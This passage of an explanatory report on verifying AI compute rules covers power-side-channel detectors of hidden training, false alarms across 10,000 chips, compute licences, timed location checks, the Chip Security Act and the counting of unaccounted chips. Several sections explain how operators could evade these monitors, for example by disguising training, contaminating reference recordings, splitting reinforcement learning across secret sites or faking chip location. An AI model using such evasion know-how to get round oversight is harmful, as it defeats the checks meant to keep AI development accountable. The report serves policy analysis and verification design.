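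A smart plug also measured the total power of one of the test computers. Several disguises made the computer's main processor work much harder, adding 100 watts or more. The plug registered this increase, which the AI chip's sensors did not detect.

### A probe on the supply cable

A reading from an outside probe never passes through the operator's chip or software, so the inspector doesn't have to trust either. The operator can change the current only by changing what the chip does. The inspector still has to trust the probe and make sure nobody tampers with it or moves it to a different chip.

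For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around the power cable of one H200, the successor to the H100. The coil senses the current's magnetic field, which they sampled about ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work, about 1.3 hours in total, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. A random forest distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

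Another 680 recordings captured training under four disguises. Even with no examples of the disguise it was tested on, the detector caught at least 99 per cent of the training for three of them. For the fourth, again a small update within a stream of inference, it caught 48 to 88 per cent, depending on the model. An extra rule that detects the dip in current during the update raised this to at least 98 per cent. Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule's threshold so that it flagged none of their ordinary inference and non-AI recordings, so those recordings cannot be used to estimate how often it would raise false alarms elsewhere. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

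An operator might object to such a fast probe because attackers have used physical measurements to recover the structure and even the weights of AI models. A slower probe may reveal less, and the detector was still about 95 per cent accurate when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256.

### A detector that learns only permitted work

Both detectors learned from labelled examples of training and other work, so they may fail on work that does not resemble those examples. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector on his own recordings. One version labelled all the permitted prompt reading as training, and the other missed every window of a hidden training run.

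Kimpson's alternative, which Scher and Thiergart had outlined in 2024, learns only from permitted work, so it needs no examples of training or of attempts to disguise it. The operator declares every job the chip will do, the inspector records the current for each, and the detector later flags anything that looks different from those recordings.

The detector is an isolation forest, which repeatedly divides the reference recordings at random points. An unusual window takes fewer cuts to separate from the rest than a typical one, and the number of cuts determines its score. Kimpson chose the score threshold so that 5 per cent of the windows in a second set of recordings of permitted work would exceed it.

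He put a coil on the cable of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current in 62 runs. All the AI work used a small language model with 168 million parameters, and consisted of generating text, processing prompts, and training, either openly or under five kinds of disguise. The chip also did non-AI work and sat idle. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training. When used as a continuous monitor, it raised an alarm whenever it flagged three windows out of five. On the test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, half of them within three seconds.

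The monitor wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of windows of text generation and 0.1 per cent of idle windows. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip generated text for only half an hour of that time and was idle for the rest. The monitor raised no alarm during text generation, though with so little data the true false-alarm rate during such work could be as high as six an hour.

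Kimpson's disguises were also easier to detect than some earlier ones. He did not tune them against this detector, and he left out the small training updates mixed with inference that had worked best in June and September.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes the reverse approach. Its detector learned only from power readings taken while Llama language models were training. It classified the training of Qwen, a different model family, as similar to Llama training, and inference as clearly different. This could help an inspector confirm that a declared training run was at least some kind of language-model training.

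#### Errors in the reference recordings

Kimpson also deliberately degraded his reference recordings to see how the monitor would fail. When he left out all idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip sat idle, which made the failure obvious.

A more dangerous failure occurred when he used idle recordings to set the cut-off but left them out of the examples of permitted work used to fit the detector. The detector then scored the idle windows as unusual, which raised the cut-off above the scores for training. The monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes, but it appeared to be working well because it raised no alarms on permitted work.

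An operator could cause the same silent failure by training while the inspector makes the cut-off recordings. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of these recordings was enough to hide the least conspicuous run. The inspector therefore has to make sure no training takes place during the recording.

She can also test the monitor by running work she knows to be training, but the test runs need to resemble the disguises she is worried about. A test with open training would have exposed the failure with the idle recordings, because that monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of such training. It would have missed the failure caused by 90 seconds of training, because the monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of open training and failed only on the hidden kind.

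Recording on a single day is not enough either. In a rough check, a reference made from one day's text generation flagged 29 per cent of the text generation on other days. An operator that serves many models would have to declare and record far more than Kimpson did, and he did not test how well the method would work in that case.

### One meter for a whole data centre

Watching each of 10,000 chips this way would take 10,000 probes. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether one meter on the site's power supply could detect training instead. Because operators keep measurements from large sites private, the researchers simulated them. They based the simulated training on published descriptions of real data centres, but they devised the inference model themselves and have not checked it against measurements. Among these studies, the largest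 test with real measurements is still the one in June, which used eight chips.

In a real run, the frequency of the beat drifts as chips heat up or one chip slows the rest. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of simulated runs with a steady beat, but only 23 per cent when the beat varied widely, so Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and searches for a strong frequency that changes only gradually. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs in a single five-minute window, with false alarms on 1 per cent of windows without a main training run. The meter can be fairly ordinary, but it must report at least twice a second and average over no more than half a second.

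Of the eight kinds of disguise tested, only varying the amount of work from one training step to the next seriously weakened the detector. The strongest version hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute windows. But a large run lasts for weeks, and weak evidence from many windows adds up. After a day, a test that combined the windows had caught 87 per cent of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent per run. Watching for longer would not have caught most of the remaining 13 per cent.

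In an experiment on an A100, the disguise meant that a model with 30 million parameters needed 93 per cent more compute to reach the same quality, or 81 per cent more after careful tuning. At the 93 per cent figure, a forbidden run that would otherwise occupy the 10,000 chips for 30 days would take 58 days. Nobody has measured how much extra compute a large model would need.

The simulated run normally used 90 per cent of the AI power at the site. The detector still worked when that share fell to 20 per cent, equivalent to 2,000 of the 10,000 chips. The study tested nothing smaller, so it does not show whether the detector would catch the slow run on 314 chips in the earlier example, which would be about 3 per cent of the site.

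The study also did not test training in which the chips are not synchronized, which may produce no shared rhythm in the power draw to detect. Nor did it test batteries large enough to smooth out the site's power draw, which some sites may install to protect the electricity grid. If a site has such batteries, the inspector could put a second meter between them and the chips.

Permitted work sometimes makes power draw rise and fall regularly. On one A100, the chip's power control produced a slow oscillation within the range that the detector searches, and bulk jobs that repeat the same calculation might do so too. An inspector would need to know which oscillations occur during permitted work at each site.

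### False alarms across 10,000 chips

A false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent seems low, but it applies to every window on every chip. A day has 2,880 windows of 30 seconds. If the 10,000 chips do only permitted work, the expected number of false alarms is

10,000 × 2,880 × 0.0306 ≈ 880,000 a day.

The table repeats the calculation for the other detectors with usable rates.

| Detector | What it judges | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day |
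|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 30 seconds of one chip's readings | 3.06% | 880,000 |
| Kimpson, single windows of text generation | 5 seconds of one chip's current | 0.6% | 1,040,000 |
| Kimpson, continuous monitor | One chip's current over time | 1 in 8.8 hours | 27,000 |
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated site | 5 minutes of the whole site's power | 1% | 3 |

The third figure is very uncertain because it rests on one alarm from a chip that was mostly idle. If the inspector's staff can investigate ten alarms a day, each chip can average no more than one false alarm per 1,000 days. Showing that a monitor is that reliable would take years of recordings from one chip, or shorter recordings from many.

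Correct flags would also be hard to tell from false ones. If ten chips were secretly being used for training, Rahman and Tajdari's detector would flag about 316 chips in each window, and only ten of those flags would be correct.

The inspector can reduce false alarms by combining windows. If errors in successive windows were independent, the chance of five false alarms in a row on one chip would be 0.0306⁵, or about 1 in 37 million. The whole site would then average less than one such sequence a day, while real training would still trigger five alarms in a row about 95 per cent of the time. The inspector could also count the flagged chips in each window. On average, 306 of the 10,000 chips would be flagged falsely, and chance alone would almost never push the count above 400. A secret run on 314 chips would raise it to about 600.

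The errors are unlikely to be independent. A chip may run the same job for hours, and if the job looks like training in one window, it will probably look like training in the next. If 2,000 chips run that job, the detector may flag all of them at once. Kimpson saw something similar with the published detector, which was wrong about every window of prompt reading. Combining windows does not correct such errors. The inspector has to find out what the job is, for instance by re-executing part of it.

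### What the training was for

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which obliges inspectors to investigate but does not prove a violation. His monitor's alarm was on for 99.8 per cent of the time the chip did undeclared non-AI work. The monitor also flagged a run that discarded every update to the weights and so produced no new model.

None of these detectors shows which model was being trained, who wanted it or why. A government might allow companies to adjust existing models but forbid them to train large new ones. As Kimpson and colleagues note, the site meter would detect the regular power fluctuations of both. To tell them apart, the inspector would need to know the size of the training run, and total energy use is a poor guide to that.

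Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less useful, because much of it is inference. The model first attempts tasks, and some chips then calculate new weights. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer that runs the attempts on the 95 per cent of its compute that inspectors monitor and calculates the new weights on the other 5 per cent, in secret data centres. A detector on the monitored chips could correctly classify every window as inference even though those chips did most of the computation for training a forbidden model.

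## Chips outside the licence and what location checks add

A chip is outside the enforcement path if it can work normally without a licence from the issuer, whether or not anyone knows where it is. An old H100 in a registered data centre is outside the path because it doesn't check for a licence, while a future chip smuggled to an unknown warehouse may still be inside it. Metering, by contrast, works only on chips that inspectors have found.

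| Kind of chip | Needs a licence to run? | What the issuer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Sold before the check existed and never updated | No | Nothing |
| From a maker that does not take part | No | Nothing |
| Consumer or general-purpose processor | No | Nothing |
| Built with the check, which someone has disabled | No longer | Nothing, or requests made for show |
| Smuggled with the check intact | Yes | Requests that may give a false location |

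A smuggled chip with a working licence check is still subject to licensing, because its allowance runs down in Shenzhen just as it would in Kuala Lumpur. When the allowance runs out, the smuggler needs another licence and has to keep deceiving the issuer to get it. If the issuer discovers the deception, it can refuse the next licence without knowing where the chip went.

The other chips in the table do not need to contact the issuer. An H100 with its original firmware contains no code for requesting a licence, and a processor from a company outside the scheme has no entry in the issuer's register. The register therefore cannot be used to estimate how many such chips exist. A chip with a disabled check leaves slightly more of a trace, because the register already lists its device ID.

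A firmware update could bring some older chips into the scheme, but the owner has to install it, and an owner who plans to break the rules will keep the old version. For now, almost every AI chip in use is outside the scheme, since nobody has publicly demonstrated a working compute licence.

Consumer processors are a harder case because they do the same arithmetic as data-centre chips. If a gaming card had a fifth of an H100's speed, 50,000 cards would match the total nominal speed of the 10,000-chip data centre. They would do much worse in a single large training run because they lack the fast links it needs, but they could still run a chatbot. Licensing them would bring millions of gamers into the scheme, so a regulator would probably leave them out and accept some loss of coverage.

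### How large the uncovered stock is

Public figures give a rough idea of the scale in China, though they count different things. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Approved chips may not have been delivered, and Eastland reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling its H200 to China. But any chips that arrived are there legally and will run without a compute licence.

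The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites an estimate that 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, were smuggled in 2024. The fund campaigns for tighter tracking, and any count of secret shipments is uncertain. If all 140,000 were as fast as an H100 and were assembled in one place, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites an estimate that more than a million Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. These were weaker models that Nvidia designed to satisfy export rules. Nvidia could legally sell such models in China for much of that time, so the figure may include some ordinary sales.

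China also designs its own chips. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors. In 2025, Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentioned reports of plans to triple China's AI chip production in 2026, but described Chinese products as far behind American ones in quality and scale. Neither figure shows how many Chinese-made chips are working in December 2026.

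The US rule of November 2026 is meant to stop buyers from getting chips through front companies. As Holland & Knight explain, chip factories now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the company that designed them has approved or authorised status. This may slow the growth in the number of chips outside the licence, but it doesn't affect chips Huawei already has.

A single developer can use several kinds of uncovered chip at once. CSIS says the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its models on a mix that included smuggled chips and chips from before the export ban. According to Infobae, Nvidia said the chip diversion that authorities and journalists had found was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. Nvidia has a commercial interest in playing down smuggling, but if it is right, a scheme that regained control of every smuggled chip would still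 leave most of China's computing power outside the scheme.

### How chips go missing

Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), told Transformer how smuggling usually works. A shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to as many as 10,000, enough to fill the data centre in the running example.

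Prosecutors have brought several smuggling cases. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* mentions March 2026 charges against three people accused of conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China, and a November 2025 indictment over shipments through Thailand and Malaysia. These are allegations, but they explain why American legislators want to know where a chip is after it leaves the country.

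### Timing a chip's reply

GPS is an unreliable way to locate a chip in a data centre because its signals often cannot get through the walls and are easy to fake, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to answer a message, and relies on a private key inside the chip.

1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
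2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
4. The server works out the farthest distance from which a signal could have made the round trip in that time.

The random number prevents anyone from recording a reply in advance. The limit on distance is

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

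Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km from the landmark. For a landmark in Kuala Lumpur, this rules out China, because even the island province of Hainan is about 1,900 km away. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km per second, so a smuggler with a chain of radio relays could answer from up to 1,500 km away in the same time, which is still closer than Hainan.

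Suppose the chip is really in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, and the smuggler puts a relay computer next to the landmark. The relay doesn't have the key to sign the random number, so it has to forward the number to Shenzhen and wait for the answer, which takes at least 25 milliseconds by fibre. Adding a delay would only make the chip look farther away.

CSIS lists VPNs, proxies and artificial delays among the ways to defeat location checks. VPNs and proxies can defeat a system that relies on a network address, and delays can defeat one that uses response time to estimate the chip's actual distance. None of them defeats a system that requires the chip's signature and uses response time only to set an upper limit on distance.

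The method's weakness is that a chip can fail the check even when it is where it should be. If congestion stretches a reply to 30 milliseconds, the reply shows only that the chip is within 3,000 km, even if it is in the next building. The server can ask repeatedly and use the fastest reply, since one quick reply is enough to show that the chip is nearby. Landmarks also have to be close to the data centres they check, particularly near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to show that a chip is not in China.

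Supporters say the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). By the formula, the complete reply must then arrive within 0.8 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to compute its signature. The server could subtract a standard signing time, but a chip whose owner found a way to sign faster would then appear nearer than it is.

Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s that used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. IAPS researchers estimated that a firmware update for rapid replies would cost under $1 million. A worldwide network, by their estimate, would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5–12.5 million a year in total. At the prices implied by the smuggling estimate, $12.5 million would buy 250 to 350 chips.

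### What the reply proves

A quick, correctly signed reply proves that something holding the chip's key was within the calculated distance when it replied. Normally this is the chip itself. But if a laboratory extracts the key, the chip's owner can copy the key to a cheap computer beside the landmark and ship the chip anywhere. Like other physical attacks, this would take work on every chip, unless somebody stole a batch of keys from the factory.

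The reply doesn't show who is using the chip or for what. In CSIS's example, a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. The reply also doesn't show that the owner obtained the chip or its export licence honestly. Unregistered chips, such as a thousand Huawei processors in the same building, would not affect the result, because a landmark can query only chips whose public keys it has.

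A chip's failure to respond to a location check is weak evidence that it was smuggled. CSIS notes that large cloud companies do not run all their chips at once, and that many data centres are behind firewalls or have no outside connection. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* adds that response times reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. This matters because the shell companies Grunewald describes typically divert chips before they are installed. The exporter could set a deadline for each delivered chip's first response and investigate those that miss it.

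IAPS suggests checking response times first, then inspecting in person or by video if something looks wrong. Operators can stage a video, and BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* warns that smugglers can show visiting inspectors non-functional replica servers after moving the real ones elsewhere. Combining visits with signed replies is stronger than using either alone. An inspector at the site could give each server a random number to sign, and a replica without the chip's key could not produce the signature.

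### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of location check a condition of exporting advanced chips. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators would add it to their annual defence bill. The Senate's version included it by November, although The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) noted that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. The version now awaiting a final vote has changed little, according to Eastland's unnamed sources.

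Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican and the act's lead House sponsor, set out a detailed June version in his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered for the House defence bill. The final wording may differ. The June text would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered exports, so that the authorities can reliably verify whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern.

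Despite its name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. The department could accept periodic inspections, a trusted company's declarations that all its chips are accounted for, timed replies to a landmark, or another method that gives significant confidence. An earlier redraft on the House Rules Committee's website had already changed the requirement from chips being "outfitted with" such mechanisms to being "secured by" them.

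A duty to check location would still leave out several groups of chips that the licence does not cover. The June text exempts chips inside the United States, chips that makers neither design nor market for data centres, and general-purpose central processors. The exemption for American sites matters because, as BISI points out, Chinese companies operating in the United States can buy the same chips there. The duty also appears to arise when a chip crosses a border or changes hands abroad, so it may miss a chip that an overseas owner bought years ago and has kept.

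The text mentions foreign-made chips mainly as a reason to relax its requirements. The department could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its other export powers had not solved the problem of a large volume of foreign chips outside the rules. A large enough supply of uncovered chips could therefore help justify removing the checks from covered ones. The department would have to send Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days before any waiver.

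*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the March version as too weak. Rehman claims no legal expertise but quotes the text at length. The act calls for "periodic" inspections, which an operator might see coming, and Rehman argues that inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice. The main deadline had also grown from 180 days to a year. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the act passes, if at all.

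The June text also made a reporting duty optional. The March text, as Rehman quotes it, required the final rule to include a duty to tell the government when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. Under the June text, the rule "may include" one. Both versions allow but do not require the department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Rehman would make the record compulsory because inspectors could later use it to verify a treaty. The record would be a useful first step towards establishing the completeness claim, though it would cover only American exports.

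The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the work would require ten full-time government employees and cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Ten people could not inspect hundreds of thousands of chips around the world, so companies would have to do most of the checking.

### The industry's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster remembers the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account. The H100 demonstration is better evidence because it shows that the method works on a current chip,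 though not across hundreds of thousands of them.

CSIS notes that changing a major chip design takes two to three years, which would make the original six-month deadline unrealistic. This is a fair objection to requiring new circuits, but a weaker one to the June text, which allows a year and does not require physical changes for location checks.

Cost is probably not the main obstacle either. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that timed replies were the cheapest option, according to Infobae's summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s account. Infobae reports that the magazine also considers them the hardest option to evade.

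The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that location features would create new weaknesses in the systems that rely on the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the checks would use the signed reports that modern chips can already produce. Reusing a tested feature reduces the risk, but new firmware can still contain flaws, so it still needs testing.

Another objection concerns privacy. In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the trade association ITI objected that one version of the bill mentioned possible "workload verification methods", which might oblige cloud companies to report what their customers compute. The June text does not contain that phrase. A timed reply would not reveal what customers compute anyway, which makes it easier for companies to accept but less useful to an inspector verifying the workload claim.

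For a licensing scheme, the most serious objection is that foreign customers may lose trust in American chips. CSIS warns that they may turn to other suppliers if they see the chips as instruments of American control, and compares this with the second thoughts Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have had about buying the F-35 fighter jet. Every customer who switches to a maker outside the scheme adds to the stock of chips that no licence can stop. Supporters expect the reverse, because reliable checks could let the United States sell to countries it now considers risky. The June text calls for the department to recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms, but doesn't guarantee them.

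### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has meanwhile begun to require tracking on its own initiative. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. According to Infobae, the company confirmed at the time that the software could detect which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it would help against smuggling.

Nvidia announced the requirement for some overseas cloud companies on 30 November 2026. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, it is meant to support Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

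Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, which is a large deployment for a new tool but fewer than the estimated number of chips smuggled in 2024 alone. The requirement applies to cloud companies that Nvidia knows and can pressure, but a shell company that plans to disappear will not install the software. Visits after delivery may matter more against that kind of smuggler.

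### Locating a chip does not stop it

None of these measures disables a chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* distinguishes timed replies from geofencing, which limits what a chip does inside or outside a set area. With timed replies alone, a chip found in the wrong country keeps working while officials decide whether to prosecute someone, seize the chip or refuse the buyer further sales. If the chip is in China, American officials probably could not seize it.

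Under the June text of the act, nothing in the section may be construed to direct the department to require a kill switch, and the department's other enforcement powers remain intact. That is weaker than the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's claim that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. A company could still add one voluntarily, and a later law could require it.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggested that regulators might eventually lock or slow chips in forbidden places, but only after manufacturers had added separate controls. A compute licence could be that control. The issuer would ask the chip for a fresh timed reply with each licence application and refuse to renew if the chip was too far from its declared site. A smuggler who had sold chips abroad could no longer pretend they were still in the declared warehouse, and the chips would stop working once their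 remaining licences ran out. Sites without an outside connection would need a visit instead. An H100 with its original firmware could fail every location check and still run at full speed.

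## Finding hidden data centres and unaccounted chips

Neither location checks nor the issuer's register can reveal a data centre full of unregistered chips. To find one, the inspector needs evidence from outside the licensing system, such as chipmakers' sales figures, satellite images, electricity records, and information from suppliers and informants.

Hidden capacity means chips or data centres that could be used to break a rule and are unknown to the people enforcing it. Enforcers can look for it by counting the world's chips and trying to account for them all, or by searching for the data centres themselves.

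### Counting the chips

In principle the count is a subtraction:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips with known owners − chips in stock or transit − chips lost, broken or retired.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten fill in the first two terms with estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the growth of AI. They report that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips and that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, they attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners.

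The unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Epoch AI usually divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) describes one million H100-equivalents as about 5 per cent of the world total, which puts the total at about 20 million, though the number of physical chips could be quite different.

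"Traced" is also too strong, because nobody followed individual chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mostly from revenue, prices and company statements. The *Methodology* for its ownership figures explains how Epoch AI then divides those sales among buyers. Nvidia, for example, has disclosed that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts have estimated each customer's share.

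The five largest owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or 14.3 million of the 20.2 million, according to Epoch AI. Adding its estimates for the AI developer xAI (550,000) and the cloud company CoreWeave (about 850,000) gives 15.7 million. The "traced" chips therefore seem to belong to these seven companies, and the remainder to everyone else.

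Much of that remainder is held openly. It includes chips owned by Tesla, which told investors it had 120,000 H100-equivalents, by dozens of smaller cloud companies, and by many of the national computing projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI". Sovereign AI brought in 15 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Epoch AI lacks a full breakdown of these owners, but an inspector with a legal right to see Nvidia's sales records could identify many of them.

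Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not cover where chips are or how they are used. If one of the seven companies were secretly helping its government break a treaty, the chips it used would still be counted among the 15.7 million.

### From 4.5 million to one million

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the 4.5 million could also be traced, "leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. They give no calculation for the reduction, which requires about 78 per cent of the 4.5 million chips to have identifiable owners. That is a guess, though a plausible one given who holds these chips.

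A million H100-equivalents have a hundred times the computing power of the 10,000-chip data centre. If they were gathered in one place and ran at 40 per cent of peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three days.

A 5 per cent error in the world total would be as large as the entire remainder of one million. In April 2026, Epoch AI found an error of that size: it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from its "Other" category. The correction removed about one million H100-equivalents from both that category and the total. An accounting error alone can therefore create or hide a remainder of this size. In most of Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence intervals for chip sales, the upper bound is about twice the lower. The world total should be more precise than its parts, since some errors cancel out, but it would have to be much more precise to make a remainder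 of one million reliable.

The count also has gaps. It covers only five chip designers and starts no earlier than 2022. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its sales totals, and it leaves out stock that Nvidia has not yet sold or delivered, which was part of an inventory worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

Under an agreement, owners could also hide working chips by reporting them as broken. Suppose the owners of 20 million chips report that 2 per cent, or 400,000, break each year. If one report in ten is false, 40,000 working chips go unaccounted for every year, enough for four data centres of 10,000 chips each. An inspector would therefore want to see the broken chips, and preferably to watch someone destroy them.

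Smuggling makes the "known owner" term less reliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. Most of these chips seem to have passed through server assemblers or small Asian cloud companies, so an inspector who traced a sale to its first buyer might record the wrong owner. But the new owner of a smuggled chip may run it in an ordinary data centre that the local authorities know well, rather than in a hidden building.

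The one million is also a worldwide figure, while an inspector usually has a particular country in mind. If she is worried about China, she should start with all the chips there. Adding the median estimate for smuggling to the 1.12 million gives about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Even if she knows these chips are in China, she still has to find out which buildings they are in.

All these figures are out of date because the ownership analysis stops at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPUs it makes with Google, equivalent to two million H100s, in the third quarter of 2026. That is a tenth of the 20.2 million.

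### How many chips have a known address

Koopmanschap and Barten also report that Epoch AI had identified the data centres that house 15 per cent of the world's chips. The figure matches Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 American sites with 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents then delivered. The 15 per cent figure seems to predate the total of 20.2 million.

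Coverage has since tripled. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports 44 per cent across 86 sites in September 2026, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the catalogue reports 46 per cent on 3 December, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79. Coverage rose because Epoch AI researched more sites, which suggests that most of the chips missing when coverage was 15 per cent were never hidden. Many of the chips still missing are probably not hidden either, since the catalogue favours large sites, the United States, and data centres that opened in 2024 or later.

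The catalogue is weaker evidence about what a search for secret sites would find. Epoch AI gets its first leads mostly from company announcements, news reports and other databases, and the owner of a secret site will try to keep it out of the news. For example, Epoch AI learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. Its researchers then searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Without the newspaper report, they would not have known which county to search.

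### Looking for the building

Three features help distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in a satellite image: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. The cooling equipment also indicates the size of the site, because almost all the electricity chips use turns into heat. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave almost exactly the same figure.

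The method can go wrong. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Those sites are enormous. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what would still be visible at smaller ones. The last two columns of the table assume that each chip runs at 40 per cent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

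| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 290 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 79 years | 290 days |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres and is conspicuous because it has so much cooling for its floor area. Cooling towers are common on very large buildings, but only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have one. That rarity alone does not make the site stand out, since about 3 per cent of commercial buildings also have central chillers, which are typical of a 1,000-chip site. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre shipping container and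 uses the kind of air conditioning found on 43 per cent of commercial buildings. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but they too can photograph only the outside, and a government can refuse them entry to its airspace.

Whether small hidden sites matter depends on the rule. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposed agreements and verification schemes, four of which limit training, with outright bans starting at thresholds between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. A hidden site with 100 chips would take a lifetime to reach 10²⁶ operations, but less than a year to reach 10²⁴. One proposal would require monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100s, and nobody could find a cluster that small from the air.

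#### Clymer's classifier

The main evidence for a detection limit near 10 megawatts comes from a data-centre classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the two smallest was a university cluster.

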